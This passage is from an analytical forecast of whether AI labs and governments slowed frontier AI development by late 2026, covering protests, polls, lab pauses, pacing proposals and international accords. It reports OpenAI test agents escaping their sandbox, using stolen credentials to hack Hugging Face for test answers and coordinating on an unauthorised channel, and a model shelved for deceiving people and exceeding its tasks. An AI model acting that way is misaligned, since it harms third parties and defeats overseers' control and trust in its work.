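No leading lab paused. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it did not commit them to stopping anything. Musk announced a new lab, xAI, that July, and several companies released models stronger than GPT-4 in 2024.

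Campaigners then turned to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that would leave humans alive, so countries should agree not to build one. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team within weeks of the statement.

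The employee letter of July 2026 asked for much less and won far more support inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Figures quoted by Mowshowitz suggest that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed on the first day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, though these percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at higher rates, and few people at xAI signed. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

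Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger and doubted that better security or oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the vague wording was necessary to get so many signatures. He is probably right, and this fits past campaigns, in which narrow demands did better than broad ones.

### Protest groups

PauseAI began in 2023. Two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In February 2026 the group and its allies marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers and called the march the largest protest yet to focus on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives a similar figure for peak attendance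 and cites the organisers' estimate of 500 for the whole day.

That September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Protest attendance grew much less than sign-ups. About two dozen people joined a San Francisco rally on 17 September (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 21 November, nearly 1,000 people marched in London for a pause (Ciudad CCS, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*). Two weeks later, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and its allies drew hundreds to a march for controls on AI and data centres (Mills 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). By comparison, the nuclear freeze campaign failed despite drawing about a million people to a single rally.

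The movement has also broadened. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026 and organised a national walkout on 20 October to "freeze AI". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies across 50 American cities and campuses, though only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI. The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include nurses, feminists and opponents of water pollution as well as AI safety groups. PauseAI UK organised its February march with a group focused on AI's existing harms, and *One year of PauseAI UK* treats the march as a success in building such coalitions. A larger coalition has more political weight, but many of its members care most about jobs or water, and limits won for those reasons might not count as a slowdown won by safety advocacy.

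Opponents of regulation have a lot of money. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation in February 2026.

### What the public wants

Campaigners started with majority support among Americans. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development, and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needed to slow down. Public Citizen supports regulation and was a partner in the October walkout, but other polls show similar majorities.

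The four polls in the table asked about a pause or the speed of AI development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives the fullest wording. The later results come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

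| Date | Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | Do you support a temporary pause, proposed by "some experts", on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger? | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| February 2026 | Pew | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
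| May 2026 | The Economist and YouGov | Is AI development moving too fast? | 71% too fast |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Verasight's wording probably raises support for a pause, because it mentions experts who want one but none of the drawbacks. Other polls suggest that Americans want AI to slow down but not to stop, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) summarises its own poll that way. In June 2026, most of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred measures for deploying AI safely over a ban or no rules.

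Support for limits on superintelligence is also strong. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults, found that 64% favoured holding off on superintelligence at least until it is proven safe, and 5% favoured the status quo.

The Hugging Face attack came between the Pew and AP-NORC polls but doesn't seem to have increased the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. Among people who gave an opinion, that share fell from 75% in the Pew poll to 65% in the AP-NORC poll. The polls aren't quite comparable, because 16% told Pew they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose a speed. Some of the fall may come from unsure people choosing "about right".

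Public opinion can't explain why company leaders changed their position in 2026, since most Americans had wanted a slower pace for three years. It also hasn't persuaded the president. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposes slowing AI for fear of China, although fewer than half of Americans rate competing with China as highly important, while about eight in ten give that rating to keeping AI under human control.

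### The attack on Hugging Face

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident in August. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that the text notes every redaction important to the conclusions.

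OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and take the answers to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two were involved. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

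Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

### Did incidents or advocacy change minds?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive credits mostly events for his support for a slowdown, and he gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

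Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He compares this to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that extra time to study today's models would be useful.

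The dates support much of the executive's account, although he rejected a pause for three years and so has a reason not to credit the people who wanted one. The employee letter followed soon after news of the attack. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the labs to pace development together, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

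Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. The post had 24.1 million views when Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) two days after the resignation. The headline of Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the complaint that Coxon did not explain what anyone should do about it. Even so, Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that after three years of steady growth everything had "completely changed" in a week.

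Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, makes the case for advocacy in *Overton window shift amnesia*. She argues that people forget how quickly the Overton window (the range of ideas a society treats as acceptable) moves. When she began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was politically impossible, that extinction was too strange a subject for a mass movement and that voters did not care enough about AI. She writes that three years later, Americans rank the danger from AI above abortion and guns as an issue, and that the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney has called the risk of extinction the country's most urgent priority.

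Elmore wrote this in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have caused the changes she describes. But campaigners didn't necessarily cause them either, because AI also became far more capable in those three years. Her main comparison is with same-sex marriage, which had little support among the adults she knew in 2000 and became legal throughout the United States in 2015. Fifteen years was quick for a change in social attitudes, but a slowdown that took that long to win would come far too late for this forecast.

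The stronger evidence for advocacy is how much was ready when the attack happened. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 research paper, had proposed that labs pause together when tests reveal dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a lab should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous abilities. Anthropic had published research in June on the need for tools to pace AI development. The state lawmakers had already passed their laws, and METR already existed to investigate. Without that preparation, the attack might have led only to tighter computer security.

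Events seem to have determined the timing, as with the facial recognition pauses of 2020. Company leaders probably spoke up in 2026 because of the incidents and the acceleration of AI research, though much of what they asked for came from earlier advocacy. Another year of campaigning without a new shock would therefore probably change less than the past year did.

### How much protest adds

Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest added to the chance of several past outcomes, counting public advocacy as protest.

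| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's emissions cuts of 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Harvard's geoengineering test called off | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's freeze on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| National CFC bans of the 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5 to 15 |
| Stricter international CFC rules from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

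Protest seems to have added least to international agreements, which are closest to what a global slowdown needs. The ranges Harrison calls "confidence intervals" are personal judgements from brief research, not statistical results. Some are open to dispute, such as the figure for the CFC bans, which looks low given that no visible disaster had prompted the bans.

The estimates also don't show what share of the credit protest deserves. If protest raised a measure's chance from 20% to 30%, it accounts for a third of the final chance. If it raised the chance from 80% to 90%, the same ten-point increase accounts for only a ninth.

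Adding Harrison's points to the base rate of 2% to 3% would count the usual effect of advocacy twice, because all 19 campaigns behind that rate involved organised advocacy. Advocacy should raise the estimate only if the AI campaign is more effective than those campaigns were.

### A test for crediting advocacy

A forecaster can judge how much credit advocates deserve for a particular measure by asking four questions:

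- **Timing:** Did advocates publicly ask for this measure before anyone adopted it, and before any incident that prompted it?
- **Stated reasons:** Did the people who adopted it give the advocates' reasons?
- **Drafting:** Did advocates write the measure, or does it closely follow one of their proposals?
- **Comparison:** Did similar industries avoid such measures when no movement was asking for them?

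Four clear yeses would justify rating the credit "high" on the coding sheet, two or three "medium", and fewer "low". The comparison question deserves the most weight because it is the only one about what would have happened without a movement. Placing outside evaluators inside AI labs, for instance, would score poorly on that question, because Amodei notes that supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

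After the US government imposed restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026, the company suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Elmore calls this "a partial pause".

The timing partly supports crediting advocates with the suspension. They had wanted a pause for three years, and the suspension came before the Hugging Face attack. But they had mainly asked labs to stop training new models, not to withdraw finished ones.

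The other answers are less favourable. Officials were reacting to what the models could do, and they later delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities, Nolan reports. They relied on export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and they do not appear to have followed any campaigner's proposal. The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption software until the 1990s, though no safety movement had demanded it and digital rights campaigners opposed the rules.

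Advocacy therefore deserves little credit for the suspension. Elmore's description also overstates the order, which cut off access to finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop developing new ones.

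## What AI companies have slowed

The market question's labs condition requires significant voluntary slowdowns at three of the top five labs. The top five by notable models released in 2025 are OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June does not count, because the US government forced it. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed frontier training and given safety as the reason.

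### Anthropic's three steps

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which could happen in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
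3. **Global coordination:** the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hoped pacing would buy "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. In October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Embedded evaluators could therefore tell the public whether a lab had slowed down, but the public might have to trust them without seeing the evidence.

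Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that labs could publish regularly. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. The computing figures would be the most useful for judging the market question, since a lab that had really slowed down should be using less of its computing power to build more capable models.

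### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait, during which the lab's researchers could continue working with older models.

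Anthropic is trying a 14-day training delay on its own models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay will apply to each model that "advances the frontier" and that the company calls it experimental.

The company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

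Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader suspected "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception this public, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and an embedded evaluator could settle it by comparing the company's training plans before and after the decision.

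Anthropic's strategy limits how far it will slow down alone. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and he thinks Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this approach also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. The objection matters for a forecast because a company that values its lead for safety as well as commercial reasons has more reason to keep any delay short.

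### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In July, OpenAI's position was that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to a company statement quoted by Mowshowitz. On 8 August, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company had paused some work on a new model, Astra, and delayed its wider release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published ten days later, gave two reasons for the slowdown, which were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on Astra for two weeks and put later training plans on hold. Reinforcement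 learning is the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. OpenAI was also rewriting the safety rules that called for the slowdown, which meant it could loosen them as well as tighten them.

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after the first reports of the pause. That day Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with other labs. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of chips has a commercial reason to train less, so safety may not have been the only motive. But OpenAI had paused before the launch created that demand, so the shortage can't fully explain the August slowdown.

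A second pause came in September, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models, according to Altman and Greg Brockman in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", a phrase quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is the clearest case of a lab giving up a finished product for safety. The model's successor, GPT-6.2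 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a better model.

### The proposal for evolving limits

Altman and Brockman want the leading labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They add that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control.

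The suggested yardstick, Pachocki's, is based on pretraining loss, where lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI measures this loss on private code kept out of training, and that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems.

Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned of drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Each lab tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A cap on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He wants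 other measures as well, and evaluators inside the labs to check them.

A lab could also cheat by training a model that never uses the letter Z. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that such a model could surely still be very capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay within the limit. They still think a simple version, in which labs agree not to lower the loss for a few months, would do some good, but they would prefer caps on the computing power that labs use for AI research.

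So far this is only an exchange of essays. Neither company has named the first limit or promised to stop at it, so the proposal can't yet count as a commitment to slow down.

### Google, xAI, Alibaba and Meta

Google's leaders endorsed slower progress in September, but Google has not announced a delay like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes testing the new model for sabotage and for attempts to cheat in training. Careful testing can delay a release by days or weeks, but nearly every lab does some, and it isn't a commitment to slow down.

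xAI's leaders endorsed slower progress too, and the company's plans point the other way. In November Elon Musk conceded that its next model was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that the following one, Grok 5, would overtake it within two or three months, the International Business Times UK reported. A company trying to catch up has less reason to slow down than one in the lead, unless the leaders' restraint is conditional on its own.

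Alibaba has made no comparable public commitment, and making one would be awkward because the Chinese government has dismissed the American appeals. Meta, which could replace xAI in some rankings, has not announced a slowdown either, although some of its employees signed the July letter and Dupré notes that it discovered a breach of its own similar to OpenAI's.

### Does antitrust law block joint limits?

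Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main legal obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and agreements to limit research can also violate the act. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to make such agreements.

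Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to train more slowly because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument, although a court might be more willing to accept a shared safety standard than a shared cap on progress.

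There are several ways around the antitrust problem. Congress could exempt safety agreements or impose the limits itself. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan, though private plaintiffs still could. Each lab can also act alone without permission, as Anthropic did with its delay, because the law restricts agreements between companies, not similar decisions they reach independently.

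Antitrust law makes a binding pact among the labs risky, but three separate public promises would still meet the labs condition. The law mainly makes those promises less likely, because no lab can safely get a private assurance that the others will follow.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project has put Anthropic's measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the effect on two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the same group's model.

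| Measure | Main assumption | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days (for dangerous capabilities in general) | Not given separately | Not given |
| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day legal wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improved model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

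Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and he calls the assumptions about the legal wait generous. They are very generous, since Congress would have to pass the law within weeks for them to hold.

The pretraining delay does so little because researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods, which will benefit the model that starts training in January. Gould and Bostock say the waiting periods also have a small effect, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he wants.

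How much these delays matter depends on how fast AI is improving. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) finds that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A delay of two to three days is 2% or 3% of a doubling time, two weeks is 13%, and five months, the longest delay in the table, is about 1.4 doubling times.

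The same arithmetic gives a rough test of whether a delay matters. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If every lab lost three days, time horizons would still grow 9.9-fold. If every lab lost a full six weeks, with no research to make up for it, they would grow 7.7-fold. Even the six-week loss would reduce the year's doublings by less than 12%, which a forecaster would struggle to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases.

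Amodei defends the six-week delay differently, calling it "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. This is a good argument that Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying, and the company announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. But the argument doesn't show that AI progress slowed. A lab can give up much of its lead without changing when somebody reaches a given capability, and if a competitor moves ahead in the meantime, the frontier is hardly delayed.

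The modelled delays could be badly wrong, because they depend on assumptions about how AI research works. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model by assuming that AI improves more slowly at judging whether research results will be useful in practice. The second milestone then arrives in February 2029, compared with the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. Restoring the original assumption moves the date to June 2027. This one assumption shifts the forecast by 20 months, several times the effect of the longest waiting period discussed here. The models are more useful for ranking the measures than for dating milestones, and in Lifland's estimates a repeated wait causes more delay than a single late start.

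The published trends show no sign of a slowdown either. METR's doubling time is from late November, after OpenAI's two pauses. Larsen and colleagues describe "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so in OpenAI's own loss figures. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November. Measurements lag behind training decisions, so a delay that began that month would not show up until some time in 2027.

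### How many labs meet the condition

Strictly defined, a slowdown requires a lab to promise it, sustain it long enough to change the lab's rate of progress, and let outsiders confirm it. No lab has done all three. OpenAI's pauses were mostly short, and it reported them after deciding on them. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait for future models, which is too short to count as significant.

Someone resolving this question generously would count any real delay to frontier training that a lab announced and attributed to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced such a delay.

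| Lab | What it has done | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training in August and September, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposed shared limits | No | Yes |
| Google | Leaders endorsed slower progress | No | No |
| Alibaba | No public commitment | No | No |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, began a 14-day wait, admitted outside evaluators | No | Yes |
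| xAI | Leaders endorsed slower progress, but the company plans to overtake Anthropic | No | No |
| Meta (if it replaces xAI) | No public commitment | No | No |

So zero of the five labs count on the strict reading and two on the generous one, and the condition needs three. Google is the most likely third, because its leaders have already endorsed the idea and it has less catching up to do than xAI. If Google adopted something like Anthropic's waiting period, a generous resolver could call the labs condition met. The resolver would still need evidence that governments had met a second condition and that the pace of development had materially changed.

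## What governments have agreed and enacted

The agreement and regulation conditions each require action by at least three of five governments: the United States, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Since September 2026 governments have set up a hotline, issued several declarations and reached an accord with companies, but none of these limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### The US-China channel

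Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington that September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

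The two governments promised only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open the channel, and they have not defined what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI".

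In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue between the two countries includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

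The channel could still make a later agreement easier. Experts told the Associated Press that working groups like these can stop problems from escalating (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Moscow and Washington agreed to set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, while the American and Chinese governments have not begun negotiating over the speed of AI development.

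Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither side would launch a major operation without a person taking part (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings restrict how armies use AI but leave companies free to build more capable models.

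### What Trump and Xi said about limits

Trump has repeatedly rejected limits on AI. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). In Shenzhen he conceded the technology had "some bad elements" but opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

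Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay "under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to boundaries, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) similarly contrasted him with Trump in November. The two leaders' positions are probably closer than these reports suggest, because Xi has not proposed any limit on the speed of development. In Shenzhen he called AI an engine of growth and urged Asian and Pacific economies to use it more.

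The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne reports that tariffs and their trade truce are unfinished business for that meeting. In their September statements the two governments set a date only for the November round of the AI dialogue. Larger meetings will follow in 2027:

- Switzerland is due to host the next in the series of global AI summits that began in Britain in 2023.
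- The United Nations plans to hold its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York.
- Britain will lead the G20.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government and leaders of AI labs. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists the aims he drew from the talks: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

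Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised to have ways to shut down their models. Signers also accepted outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

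The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. It matters more for this forecast that the signers want AI to spread. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) opens by calling for AI that is "widely available to all" and presents safety as a foundation for adoption. A lab could keep every promise in it, including the one about shutdown mechanisms, while training new models as fast as before.

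### The UN and British proposals

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The call is not binding. If governments took the full year, they would finish about five weeks before the market question closes. The landmine treaty, which moved quickly by diplomatic standards, took 14 months from Canada's invitation to signature. At that pace, negotiations that began in December 2026 would end in February 2028.

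Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" a week later. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that under the plan Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham also warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had reported Britain's plan to take international AI standards to the G20 after the Paris meeting.

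The Manchester Compact is the most plausible way to meet the agreement condition, because all five top-ranked countries belong to the G20. If its members promised to keep people in charge of AI research, a generous resolver could count that as a limit on one type of AI development, fully automated self-improvement. But the G20 works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has already asked it not to govern AI, so American diplomats could weaken the text, as they did in the talks on autonomous weapons. In recent years, G20 leaders have met between September and December, so the compact would probably come too late to change the pace of development before the deadline.

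### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

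Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Controls:** the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure that models don't break into outside systems.
2. **Internal checks:** a team inside the company confirms that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
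3. **External checks:** an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
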